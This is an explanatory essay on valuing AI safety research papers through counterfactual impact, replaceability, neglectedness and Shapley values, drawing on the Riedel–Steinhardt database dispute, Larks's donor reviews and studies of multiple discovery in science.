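# Counterfactual impact and neglectedness in valuing AI safety papers

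## What counterfactual impact, replaceability and neglectedness mean

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of it concerns existential risk (human extinction or a comparable loss) from transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The field's output is mostly papers, and several groups have to judge their value. Donors and, with larger sums, grant-makers want to know which organisations turn money into useful results. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, the foundation Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups that work on the arrival of transformative AI. (The foundation is also Transformer's main funder.) People who compile databases of safety papers have to decide what to list. Researchers choosing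 a topic have to estimate the value of a paper that does not exist yet.

Paper and citation counts are easy to get, but neither is enough to determine counterfactual impact. A citation records that a later author mentioned a paper, not what that author would have done if the paper had never appeared. Suppose two papers have 400 citations each. Without the first, a nearly identical paper would have come out the same autumn and collected most of those citations. Without the second, nobody would have looked at the problem for ten years. The counts are equal, but the first paper's funder got much less for the money. Counting papers is even cruder, since a team can split one result into three papers. Both counts also miss part of the field's work because some safety researchers, as Transformer describes, publish first or mainly on LessWrong, a web forum.

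### Two teams and one result

Suppose Team A publishes a method in January for finding hidden triggers, which are phrases that make a language model misbehave and that its developer never noticed. Team B, working on the same problem without knowing about Team A, would have published an equivalent method in September.

The counterfactual impact of Team A's paper is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Without the paper, the method would still have existed from September on, so Team A added eight months of having the method, plus whatever followed from those months. The eight months are the paper's lead time, which is how much sooner a result exists because of the paper. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work, and here it is high.

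Team A's paper is a speed-up, a contribution that brings forward a result that would have come anyway. If Team B did not exist and nobody else would ever have found the method, the same paper would be a creation, a contribution without which the result would never have come. It would also count as a creation if the rival method would have arrived only after developers had released the models it was supposed to check, because by then it would have been too late to matter. Whether a paper is a speed-up or a creation therefore depends on deadlines as well as rivals, and the value of an eight-month speed-up depends on what people do with the extra time.

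Other details can complicate the comparison. If Team B's method would have been worse, Team A's impact also includes the difference in quality, which lasts past September. If Team B drops the project in January because Team A published first, the comparison should also include whatever Team B works on that spring instead. If Team B publishes in September anyway, its paper has almost no counterfactual impact, although the work is as good as Team A's, because the method is already available. But without either paper the method would not exist, so the two impacts, eight months of earlier access and almost nothing, do not add up to the value of the method.

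That result follows from the definition of counterfactual impact, which compares two worlds that differ by one piece of work, with everything else left as it was. A funder deciding on one grant needs that comparison, but a prize committee trying to divide credit fairly between Team A and Team B needs a different one.

### The argument about careers

The reasoning comes from advice about which jobs do the most good. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) describes a graduate called Sophie who has two offers. She can work as a doctor in the developing world on an average of $50,000 a year, or take a career that pays $150,000, live on a third of it and give the rest to the best charities she knows of. As a doctor she would save ten lives a week. But charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned hers down, someone slightly less good would take it and save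 perhaps nine, which means Sophie adds about one. If she turned down the well-paid job, whoever took it would probably give little away, so the charities would lose most of her donations.

Replaceability contributes less to this argument than the ten-against-nine example suggests. MacAskill estimates, with figures he calls conservative, that a typical graduate would make 40 times as much difference by donating as by working for a charity. Her donations would pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and half the benefit of her own charity job would have happened anyway. Replaceability therefore supplies only the last factor of two in the total (2 × 10 × 2), at a rate of 50% compared with 90% in the Sophie example. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that real cases of replacement can be considerably more complex.

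80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) corrects, and partly apologises for, the careers-advice organisation's earlier statements on replaceability. In its early days it had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero once one allows for the replacement. People used the idea to excuse harmful jobs, because someone else would do the harm, and to dismiss useful ones, because someone else would do the good. The correction rejects both uses. The argument establishes only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks. How much smaller is an empirical matter, and 80,000 Hours gives reasons to expect that the gap is often modest. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the next-best candidate may be a good deal worse, and the displaced candidate is free to do something useful elsewhere.

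In a later podcast conversation, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) try to quantify replaceability. Benjamin Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, divides a person's true impact by their apparent impact. A surgeon who seems to save 100 lives, but saves only ten more than would have been saved without them, has a replaceability factor of 10%. The name is awkward because the factor falls as the person becomes easier to replace. Considering only supply and demand in the job market, Todd guesses that the factor averages 0.5, which Koehler calls "suspiciously convenient". He also thinks a correction of about this size is small compared with the other uncertainties in choosing a career, such as how much good the organisation does in the first place.

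The knock-on effects are harder to determine. Todd observes that they partly offset replacement. If nobody else would have taken the job, all the good it does is yours, and if somebody would have, you have freed that person for other work. Koehler objects that the freed person may find no good role left to fill. *Replaceability with differing priorities* adds that the person you displace may care about different things, and so treats part of your impact as a contribution to their goals and not to yours.

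Most of this carries over to papers. The job that nobody else would fill is like a result that nobody else is pursuing, the better candidate is like a better version of the paper, and the displaced candidate is like Team B, which is looking for a new project in January. If Team B's members have no particular interest in safety, their next project may be unrelated to it.

Replaceability works differently for papers than for jobs in two ways. First, a second surgeon operates on different patients, but a second copy of a published method is worth very little because everybody can already use the first. Second, a hospital fills a vacancy once, whereas a result that one team fails to produce can still come later from another. The impact of taking a job therefore depends mainly on how much better you are than your replacement, while the impact of a paper depends mostly on how much sooner the result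 comes. That can be anything from a few days sooner to a result that would never otherwise have appeared. Todd's advice not to worry much about a correction of about one half may be sound for careers, but it offers little reassurance when valuing papers.

A researcher can also be hard to replace while writing papers that are easy to replace. In a conversation with Koehler and colleagues, Todd said he believes the number of English barristers is fixed, so each newcomer displaces someone, whereas employers in some fast-growing fields hire everyone above a certain bar. He put AI safety close to the second kind because, by his account, almost anyone good enough could find a group to fund them in 2020. A new researcher in such a field adds to it, but their papers may still be replaceable if another team would soon publish the same work.

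### Topics and single results

Neglectedness is how little work has been done or progress made on a problem relative to what it needs. Authors measure it differently. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* counts the people or dollars already going to a problem. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, discusses that definition and two others, one of which is how much more you care about a cause than the rest of society does.

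Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so an extra dollar tends to do less on a crowded problem than on a neglected one. 80,000 Hours adds the condition that others must be neglecting the problem for bad reasons. If they avoid it because nobody can make progress on it, its neglectedness is not a reason to work on it.

Neglectedness describes a topic, and replaceability describes a single result. Even if Teams A and B are the only two groups in the world working on hidden triggers, which would make the topic extremely neglected, Team A's paper has a lead of only eight months. Conversely, hundreds of groups may work on a topic and all miss the same idea, so a paper that supplies it can be years ahead.

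*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes a similar point with nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing it, but only a small fraction goes to reducing its effects, for example by working out how to produce food without sunlight. The essay proposes measuring neglectedness for each solution instead of for the whole problem. A commenter who works in biotechnology gives a good warning about this, based on interviewing at a start-up that builds sensors out of aptamers, a type of molecule that binds to chosen targets. The start-up had almost no competitors if it was counted as an aptamer-sensor company, but a great many if it was counted as a company that sells laboratory tests.

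People who value papers can make the same mistake, because any paper is unique if it is described narrowly enough. The description that matters is what the result lets people do. Team A's method may rest on a statistic that Team B would never have thought of, but that makes no difference to a developer who wants to find hidden triggers and would have had a way to do so by September anyway.

Still, the neglectedness of a topic is evidence of how replaceable its results are, since fewer groups working on it means fewer that could have produced the same result. A funder with a week to assess 300 papers won't have time to look into each paper's rivals, and will rely on the topic's neglectedness instead. That is reasonable as long as the funder remembers that neglectedness is only a proxy for replaceability.

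### Mainstream and safety-motivated research

Some funders and researchers ask whether mainstream machine learning would have produced a result, which is a narrower question than whether anyone would have. Mainstream machine learning here means academic and industrial research on learning systems that is not motivated by catastrophic risk. Safety-motivated research is work that people choose because it may reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI. The distinction is based only on researchers' reasons for choosing a topic, so mainstream work can still make systems safer and safety-motivated work can produce nothing useful.

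An early form of this idea appears in the career argument. In the 2020 conversation, Koehler suggests that the main thing to avoid is a job that someone indifferent to its impact would do just as well, and Todd broadly agrees. One of Todd's contrasting examples is an academic who shifts their research to important questions that colleagues would not have studied.

The line used to be easier to draw. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings drew many of today's researchers into the field, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute outside the universities about 25 years ago. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently, most academics wrote off the people who worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Those people built their own training programmes, funding and places to publish. In 2023, Krueger wrote that when he asked researchers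 outside academia why they did not submit to machine learning conferences, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

Since then, safety has become a popular subject in ordinary computer science departments and at the conferences where they publish. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls it a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Interviews and one programme's applications are better evidence of interest in safety than of research output.

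Motives have become harder to read as a result. Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that some academics who study language processing have taken up mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, because students need advisers and funders need people to fund. It is not obvious whether such a professor's next paper counts as safety work or mainstream work. Transformer reports that researchers in language processing also complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. If they are right about a given paper, its lead time is zero, because the mainstream had the result first.

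This makes it harder to say what the mainstream would have done. Suppose Team B is a university group that took up hidden triggers after reading the work of safety researchers. Without Team A's paper, Team B would still have delivered the method in September, so Team A gets credit for a lead of eight months. Without any safety-motivated research, Team B may never have started, so the safety field as a whole may deserve credit for the method. People who disagreed in 2020 about which papers belonged in a database of safety research were partly disagreeing about which of these comparisons to use.

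## Choosing a rule: exclude, set a threshold or discount

In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI). They wanted to help donors assess safety organisations by their output, and to give later projects, such as a living review of the field, something to build on. The catalogue aimed to include nearly all the formal papers that 17 organisations with a declared interest in safety had produced since 2016, about 360 items. It also held about 570 other items, such as blog posts, older work and papers from elsewhere.

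According to the appendix to the announcement, a paper qualifies only if its contents are directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well and substantively inform that challenge. It need not mention transformative AI, because Riedel and Deibel did not want to penalise authors who leave it out for the sake of appearances. Relevance to safety is not enough, since far too many papers are relevant. Riedel and Deibel give the example of work on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), which they attribute to near-term safety and the wish for more capable systems. The rule that caused the argument excludes a paper if people would likely have written it even without any concern about transformative AI. The remaining conditions are looser. A paper must have some content on safety and not only on capabilities, address researchers, and clear a low bar for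 seriousness, with or without peer review.

Taken literally, this is a very strict counterfactual test. It has no time limit, so a result that mainstream machine learning would have reached in fifteen years fails just as one it would have reached next month does. It also compares the world with one that has no safety-motivated research at all, rather than one that lacks only the paper in question. Riedel and Deibel concede that judging motivation is subjective. They also say that the criteria do not measure quality, and that they aim to support researchers who are motivated by the safety of transformative AI and help them find each other's work. So leaving a paper out was not meant to imply that it was worthless. But donors were supposed to use the database to compare organisations, and in that comparison an omitted paper counts as zero.

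### The argument over Hendrycks's papers

The dispute took place in the comments on the announcement's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, complained that the list leaned towards large organisations such as DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He pointed to two 2019 papers with Dan Hendrycks as first author, both on out-of-distribution robustness, which is reliable behaviour on inputs that differ from the training data. One introduced AugMix, a way of training image classifiers on mixtures of altered pictures. The other provided a test of how well classifiers cope with common corruptions such as blur and noise. The database included only the AugMix paper, which had DeepMind co-authors, although the other had four times as many citations and would have topped the database's 2019 list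 by a wide margin. Steinhardt thought this kind of bias would hurt junior doctoral students most. He also asked for two papers from Zico Kolter's group, by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen, on proving that a network is robust, to be added.

Riedel answered that the tilt was towards safety organisations rather than large ones, and if anything towards small ones, because they tend to answer his emails. He did not question the quality of Hendrycks's work, but he thought it would still have happened if nobody did research for the sake of transformative AI safety, and he asked whether that was wrong. He added the Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen papers for the time being and guessed that the following year's review would drop them as too near-term.

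Steinhardt thought it was wrong. He agreed that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought it unreasonable to require papers to be that hard to replace. He believed most of the listed papers from DeepMind and from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) would fail the same test, and he could not see how they differed from the ones Riedel wanted to drop. The database listed DeepMind's work on adversarial robustness fairly fully but ignored the same kind of work from elsewhere, and some of the DeepMind papers were follow-ups to Wong's. Riedel replied that he would drop most of those too. Applying the stricter rule to everybody largely settled Steinhardt's worry about younger researchers, but the two still disagreed about the rule itself.

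Steinhardt also argued that Riedel had confused two criteria, counterfactual impact and motivation. He accepted counterfactual impact as a good measure, in that one should be less excited about a paper that was likely to appear soon anyway. But he thought this had little to do with motivation, and that people who try to judge motivation end up relying on an organisation's brand. Riedel said that by "motivation" he meant whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, not whether an author was altruistic. He later described the papers he wanted as those that safety researchers are unusually likely to want to read and that safety donors will want to fund.

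By this point the two were discussing three separate tests: why people chose the topic, whether the paper would exist without safety concerns, and how much the topic helps with safety. A paper can pass some and fail others. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem out of curiosity, nobody else would have proved it for fifty years, and it turns out to be essential for building a safe system. The theorem fails the written criterion, because concern about transformative AI didn't motivate it, yet its counterfactual impact is enormous. Conversely, a team of deeply worried researchers may publish something that a company was going to release the following month. Steinhardt is right that motivation and counterfactual impact are different. A topic that interests people only for safety reasons has fewer potential authors, so motivation is still a useful clue to counterfactual impact, but it doesn't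 settle the question.

### Busy topics and the papers that opened them

Steinhardt's best argument concerned verification, or proving that a network behaves correctly on every input in some range instead of testing it on a sample. He wrote that many people think verification will help with transformative AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had discussed it, and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was excited about it. Steinhardt's intuition was that if a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and got little attention from academics, their papers would reliably have met the database's criteria.

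In fact many academics work on verification. Steinhardt attributed this to two early papers, one by Wong and Kolter and one by Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues (including Steinhardt himself), which showed promising approaches that others built on. He considered this strictly better than the imaginary MIRI case, yet the database would have included the MIRI papers, which nobody followed up, and excluded the two that started a field. He said that either the MIRI papers should not have been included, or there are two kinds of verification and only one is relevant, or the database was selecting on something other than actual impact.

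An assessor can easily make the mistake he was pointing to by seeing that sixty groups now work on verification, concluding that the topic needs no help from safety researchers, and marking down every paper on it. If an early paper brought in fifty of those groups, they are part of its impact, not evidence that somebody else would have written it. The assessor should estimate how many groups would have been working on the problem if the paper had never appeared, and the best evidence for that is the state of the field just before it did. A paper from the sixty-first group may deserve very little credit, even though the topic is the same, because the field was already crowded. Steinhardt accepted this. He wanted the database to include only early robustness or verification work that led to an important line of research, and he suggested the first papers on adversarial examples on the same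 grounds.

Steinhardt's argument does depend on the papers having caused the growth that followed them. The same growth would be expected if several groups were already about to have the idea. Steinhardt worked on one of the papers, which gave him some reason to know but also a reason to see it generously. Two groups opened the line of work, which makes each look less necessary. The time between their papers belongs in the estimates of lead time.

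Riedel agreed that this was inconsistent but said that the imaginary MIRI papers should have been excluded too. He thought he might have included them partly because MIRI would have explained their connection to transformative AI, which would have either helped him see it or misled him, as a non-expert, into seeing more of a connection than there was. He said an ideal database would include notable papers with a less direct link to safety, but he could not do this in practice. As a layman, he could not tell from the abstracts that the two verification papers were notable, and a raw citation count would not help because he would need to know how many of the citations came from safety papers. He and Deibel had tried consulting people and following reference lists, but both took too long for the number of new papers they found. The database was a side project that involved classifying more than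 1,500 papers.

He had therefore started from what he could manage. He called it absolutely crucial that the criteria not require him to judge importance, which was too hard, or let in everything relevant to safety, which was too much. He also wanted to include everything explicitly about transformative AI, and to avoid excluding people who worked in places where mentioning it would seem too weird. Steinhardt replied that these requirements did not settle the cases they were arguing about and that a fifth criterion was needed, but he could not think of one that would be quick to apply.

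Riedel's constraints are a good reason for a volunteer with 1,500 papers to use a crude filter, but they don't affect the value of the excluded papers. A funder considering one large grant has time to ask three specialists what the field looked like before the paper came out.

### The annual reviews by Larks

A donor who writes under the name Larks was meanwhile facing the same problem. Each year from 2016 to 2021, Larks reviewed the output of the safety organisations and compared it with their budgets, somewhat as a securities analyst compares possible investments. In 2017, Larks praised MIRI's mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason, because people not motivated by AI safety seemed unlikely to produce it, and few outside MIRI would do so even among those who were. This reasoning compares MIRI with both the mainstream and the rest of the safety field, while the database's criterion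 includes only the comparison with the mainstream.

The 2018 edition briefly discussed near and far safety research. Near research makes today's systems safer, in the hope that transformative AI will grow out of them. Far research deals with problems that superintelligent AI would raise and that ordinary machine learning would not solve or make irrelevant as a side effect. Larks did not know how to weigh the two against each other.

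In 2019 Larks changed the wording, calling a safety result less attractive to fund "to the extent that" capabilities research would produce it as a by-product (the example was self-driving cars). Near research gave faster feedback but was "more replaceable". Far research was less likely to come from researchers with no interest in safety, but it required much more faith in theoretical arguments that nobody could check against experience. The 2020 and 2021 editions repeat these descriptions word for word.

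The 2018 passage sorts problems into those that will get solved anyway and those that will not, but from 2019 on Larks treats the difference as one of degree. Larks's donations followed the later version. In 2019 Larks planned to give to CHAI again, although a considerable part of its work was on near-term issues, because its output was impressive and there were few other opportunities to fund technical safety research. Larks had donated to MIRI for years because its work was so hard to replace, but gave it nothing that year. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results, and Larks could not in good faith fund work that outsiders could not assess. Larks therefore treated replaceability as lowering the value of near-term research without eliminating it, and did not consider low replaceability enough to justify a grant.

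### Three rules applied to four papers

The exchange and the reviews suggest three rules. Under exclusion, a paper gets no credit if mainstream machine learning would eventually have produced its result. Under a threshold, a paper gets full credit if its lead time exceeds a fixed number of years, and none otherwise. Under a discount, credit rises continuously with lead time.

A simple discount needs one formula. Let V be what the paper would be worth if nobody else would ever have produced the result, L its lead time and H the number of years for which having the result matters. Then

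credit = V × L / H, up to a maximum of V.

The table applies the rules to four invented papers, using a threshold of two years and an H of ten years. The last is Team A's method for finding hidden triggers, which has an eight-month lead over Team B.

| Paper | V | Lead time | Exclusion | Threshold | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem about ideal agents | 10 | Nobody else would ever prove it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
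| Training method for robustness | 100 | 3 years | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Test set for robustness | 100 | 20 months | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Team A's hidden-trigger method | 60 | 8 months | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Exclusion gives all the credit to the least useful result, because it ignores how much a paper is worth and how long the world would otherwise have waited. It also gives no credit to any result that others would ever have produced, however late. If mathematicians would have proved the theorem forty years later, it gets no credit under exclusion, even though nobody who needed it within ten years would have had it. The discount still gives it 10. A defender of exclusion could reasonably say that "would have produced" means "would have produced in time to matter", but that turns the rule into a threshold.

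Under exclusion, Steinhardt's remark about three years implies that Hendrycks's papers should not count. Under the discount, it implies that they deserve substantial credit, as shown by the training method's 30 points against the theorem's 10. He did not propose a threshold, but if three years of irreplaceability is too much to ask, any threshold he would accept has to be lower.

With a threshold, small errors near the line have large effects. If the funder has underestimated the test set's lead by six months, correcting the error raises the test set's credit from 0 to 100 under the threshold, but only from 17 to 22 under the discount. Nobody can estimate lead times to within six months, so a rule this sensitive to a six-month error will mostly reward luck. The problem shrinks if the funder multiplies V by the probability that the lead exceeds two years, instead of applying a yes-or-no test,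 but this turns the threshold into a kind of discount.

The discount is harder to apply than exclusion because it needs estimates of V and L for every paper, while exclusion needs only a guess about whether people outside safety would have cared. The estimate of V is often the less certain of the two, and changing the rule doesn't make V easier to estimate. The result also depends on H. If transformative AI were two years away and only the time before it counted, the training method's three-year lead would make it count as a creation and get the full 100 points, and the test set would get 83.

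Discounting is the best of the three rules for valuing papers, because it is the only one that approximates what getting a result earlier is worth. A database must either include or exclude each paper, so it needs a threshold, and a low one of perhaps a year would keep most of the work that both Riedel and Steinhardt thought good. Exclusion makes sense for someone who lacks the resources to estimate lead times at all, provided that readers don't mistake the filter for a valuation.

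### Two teams who would each have done the work

All three rules share a problem, already partly visible in the pair of verification papers. If Team A and Team B publish equivalent methods in the same week, neither paper has any counterfactual impact, since the other would have been enough. The rules therefore seem to give nobody credit for a method worth 60 points.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues from cases like this that the usual formula for counterfactual impact fails when several parties are involved. He recommends replacing it with the Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. He describes himself as pretty confident, with enthusiasm "on the verge of partisanship". A player's Shapley value is the amount they add when they join the group, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

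Two teams can arrive in two orders. In each order, the first team adds 60 and the second adds nothing. Each team's average is (60 + 0) / 2 = 30, so each gets half the credit. These orders are imaginary and don't depend on who published first.

The calculation can still take account of actual publication dates through the value of having each team's work. In the case where Team A publishes in January and Team B in September, suppose the horizon is ten years and each month of having the method is worth 0.5 points. Team A's paper alone would be worth 60 points, Team B's alone 56, and both together 60, because Team B's paper adds nothing once Team A's is out. Team A adds 60 points if counted first and 4 if counted second, an average of 32. Team B adds 56 if counted first and nothing if counted second, an average of 28. Counterfactual impact gives Team A 4 points and Team B none. Both measures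 rank Team A higher, but averaging gives it eight times as much credit.

The usual formula can also give out too much credit. If one team builds the data set and another the method, and neither is any use alone, removing either one destroys the whole 60 points. Each team then has a counterfactual impact of 60, for a total of 120. Shapley values give them 30 each. According to the forum's reference entry *Shapley values*, the shares add up to the total value, players who contribute the same amount get the same credit, and the order in which they choose to collaborate doesn't matter. In the three-player card game in *shapley values an introductory example*, the shares add up to the 300 points of the team's hand.

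*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further and calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value where people cooperate. Other forum users have disagreed, mostly using examples about donations.

One critic imagines a project, P, that needs $1,000 from each of two donors and produces 15 units of value. The other donor has already paid. You can complete P with your $1,000 or spend it elsewhere and produce 10 units. Your Shapley share of P is 7.5, so if you apply the method in a simple way, you spend the money elsewhere and the world loses 5 units. The critic suggests treating people who have already committed as part of the environment and computing Shapley values only among the rest. That fixes the example, because with one player left the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value.

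In another example, you have $5,000 and two options. You can give it to a programme that will save three lives, but which has no use for more than $5,000 and is 99.9% likely to get that from someone else if you don't give. Or you can save one life that nobody else would pay to save. A naive Shapley calculation credits you with 1.5 lives for the first option and 1 for the second. Your counterfactual impact is 0.003 lives for the first and 1 for the second, which is plainly the better guide to where to give.

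Deciding who the players are is difficult in practice. If a third group would have carried out the same idea but gave up when it heard about Teams A and B, it is unclear whether it deserves a third of the credit for a paper it never wrote. Leaving it out makes the shares depend on who happened to finish, but including it gives credit for intentions. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of players. Two teams form four possible combinations, counting the empty one, and ten teams form 1,024, each of which needs its own estimate of value. Sempere considers the difficulty of calculation one of the main obstacles to wider use, and wrote a calculator to help.

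### Rewarding authors and choosing the next grant

The critics' examples are all about what to fund next, and Sempere's method does badly on them. It does better at dividing credit for finished work. One critic made a similar distinction, arguing that Shapley values do not help funders choose what to fund, except indirectly, when used to reward past work and judge track records. This critic thought funders with bad counterfactual estimates should improve those estimates.

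How credit is divided matters because researchers respond to it. If a prize committee paid Teams A and B according to their counterfactual impact, both would get nothing for the same-week result, and researchers would learn to avoid any problem that others might also find important. In the January and September case, the first team would get all the credit, which rewards hurrying and keeping quiet about one's plans. Splitting the credit 32 to 28 removes most of that incentive, but it also rewards duplication generously, and giving Team B 28 points will probably lead more teams to do what Team B did. For judging whether a team is any good, though, 32 and 28 are the better guide, since both teams showed that they could do the work.

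Riedel and Deibel made a similar choice when they counted output by organisation. They split each paper and its citations equally among the organisations behind it, although they expected that one had sometimes contributed much more. An equal split matches the Shapley value if the organisations were interchangeable or all necessary, and otherwise it is a convenient approximation.

A funder choosing the next grant would be wrong to count 32 points for Team A if Team B already has its money and is sure to deliver in September. Funding Team A would then bring the result forward by only eight months, which is worth 4 points. But Team B is rarely certain to deliver. Suppose it has a 70% chance of finishing, nobody else is working on the problem, and Team A is sure to succeed. Then funding Team A adds 4 points if Team B finishes and 60 if it doesn't, an expected 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 60 = 20.8 points.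 Much of what looks wrong with counterfactual impact in the two-team case comes from assuming the other team is certain to deliver.

This kind of certainty is most dangerous when there are two funders. If each expects the other to pay for the work, each correctly calculates that its own grant would add almost nothing, and the method is never developed. Shapley values would give both funders a reason to contribute, and the reference entry recommends them as adjustment factors for coordination problems like this. A simpler remedy is for the funders to talk before either decides. If they then act as one, their joint grant is worth the full 60 points.

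## Estimating when other researchers would have produced the result

Calculating the discount requires a lead time for each paper, which the examples so far have assumed. Because nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper, an assessor has to estimate the lead time from rival papers, from what other groups were doing at the time, and from studies of how often scientists duplicate each other's work.

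### Stating the result and finding its rivals

The estimate starts with a description of the result that is specific enough to judge whether another paper meets it. For Team A, "progress on hidden triggers" is too broad. Dozens of papers would meet that description, and most would be useless to a developer who had lost Team A's method. "A method that finds unknown trigger phrases in a large language model with about a day of computing" is better because it describes what the result lets people do.

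In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, recounts a later critic's objection. Schmookler argued that the list treated different inventions of the same kind as the same invention. For example, Henry, Morse, Steinheil, and the partners Cooke and Wheatstone each had a different electric telegraph. An assessor who treats similar results as identical will count too many rivals and set the lead time too low.

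The assessor next looks for papers that meet the description and dates each one by its first public version. In machine learning that is usually a preprint, which may appear months before the conference paper. When several teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to cite them together, and Bikard used this pattern to build a method for finding duplicate discoveries. An assessor can do the same by hand, by reading twenty papers that cite the one in question and noting which others repeatedly appear in the same brackets.

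In one of Bikard's examples, teams in San Diego, Philadelphia and Seattle each found that the immune cells that kill infected cells need help from a second type of cell when they first meet an infection, or they respond poorly the next time. The first team submitted its paper on 3 December 2002, and *Nature* published it on 20 February 2003. The other two submitted theirs on 13 January and 11 February, before the *Nature* paper came out, so neither can have got the idea from reading it in print. *Science* published both on 11 April. Without the first paper, the finding would still have appeared 50 days later, so its lead time is 50 days, and the lead time of each of the others is zero.

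The assessor's list of rivals should also include groups that never published a result. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that we ordinarily know who made a discovery but not how many others were working on the same problem without solving it. One of those others might have succeeded a year later. A group belongs on the list if it had the idea, the means and a motive. In Team A's case, the idea might appear in a workshop talk, and the means would include access to a large enough model. Motive matters because a company that could have built the method in a month, but had no reason to want it, probably would not have built it. Specialists often know about unfinished projects, including any that people dropped in January because Team A had published.

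The next step is to estimate how much each group relied on the paper. Researchers usually explain in the introduction what their method builds on, and they can say what they already had in a draft on the day the paper came out. The DeepMind papers that followed up Wong's show that DeepMind had the skill and the interest. That is some evidence that it might have found his method by itself, but not proof that it was about to.

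The last step is to write the lead time as a probability distribution that includes some chance of "never". The assessor also needs a base rate, because the groups they can name will not cover every possibility.

### How often scientists duplicate each other

Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, took the strongest position. In a 1961 paper that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that several people make independently. On this view, discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. Merton pointed to Cavendish, many of whose results stayed unknown after his death until others rediscovered them.

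Merton and Elinor Barber collected 264 multiples from historical accounts, but they never published the list, and Bikard could find no detailed description of how they compiled it. Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like this show that duplication is possible but not how common it is. Estimating that also requires counting the discoveries that only one team made.

Merton himself qualified the claim in 1963, writing that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. One of those conditions is presumably that enough competent people are trying. If a funder avoids "wasteful duplication" by paying for just one team, a discovery that looked inevitable may not happen for a long time.

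Price, a historian of science, offered a model of how chance produces multiples. A thousand blindfolded men each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, about 37% of the apples stay on the tree, one man picks each of another 37%, and two or more men reach for each of the remaining 26%. Bikard writes that 37% of the picked apples go to a single hand, but the correct figure is 58%, and 37% is the proportion of men who get an apple to themselves. The difference matters when valuing papers, because a historian counting discoveries in this model would find 42% of them duplicated, whereas a funder who chose a man at random would find that he had a rival 63% of the time. The apples still on the tree stand for discoveries nobody makes, which is why an estimate of when others would have produced a result needs to give some probability to "never".

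Bikard wanted a list that did not depend on historians' judgement. He took 42,106 articles that 15 leading journals published between 2000 and 2010 and looked at which pairs of papers they cited. He counted two papers as twins if they had no author in common, appeared within one calendar year of each other, and were both cited by more than half of the articles that cited either. Whenever his program could read the text of an article that cited both, the two citations also had to be side by side. He found 720 pairs, covering 1,246 papers and 578 discoveries. The papers in a pair came out 1.8 months apart on average, and 267 pairs appeared in the same issue of the same journal. The larger data set that accompanies *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) has 10,927 pairs. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, it also gives four measures of how alike the two papers are,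 so that users can choose their own cut-off.

These data sets are useful for studying duplicates, but they don't show how often duplication happens, because most papers never attract enough citations to be included. Clancy brings together several sources that come closer to giving a rate. Hagstrom surveyed mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in 1966 and found that 63% had been scooped (somebody else had published their result first) at least once in their careers. 1.2% said they had already been scooped on their current project. Clancy reasons that if people were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being scooped on any one project was about 2.5%.

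Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data. They studied structural biology, the field that works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, from 1999 to 2017. Researchers in this field normally deposit a finished model in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working on closely related proteins at the same time, regardless of which published first. They found such overlap for 2.9% of proteins. The scooped teams mostly published anyway and received about 20% fewer citations than the teams that published first. Machine learning has no such archive, so an assessor has to ask researchers whether others were working on the same result.

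Other measures vary widely. Painter and colleagues found that 5.6% of new technical words in evolutionary medicine first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, although some of those papers may have shared an author. Disputes over who invented something first involve only about 0.02% of US patents. Clancy considers 2–3% plausible for academic papers and treats it as the annual chance that someone else will publish the result. If that chance stays constant, there is a 54–67% probability that nobody else will publish it within twenty years.

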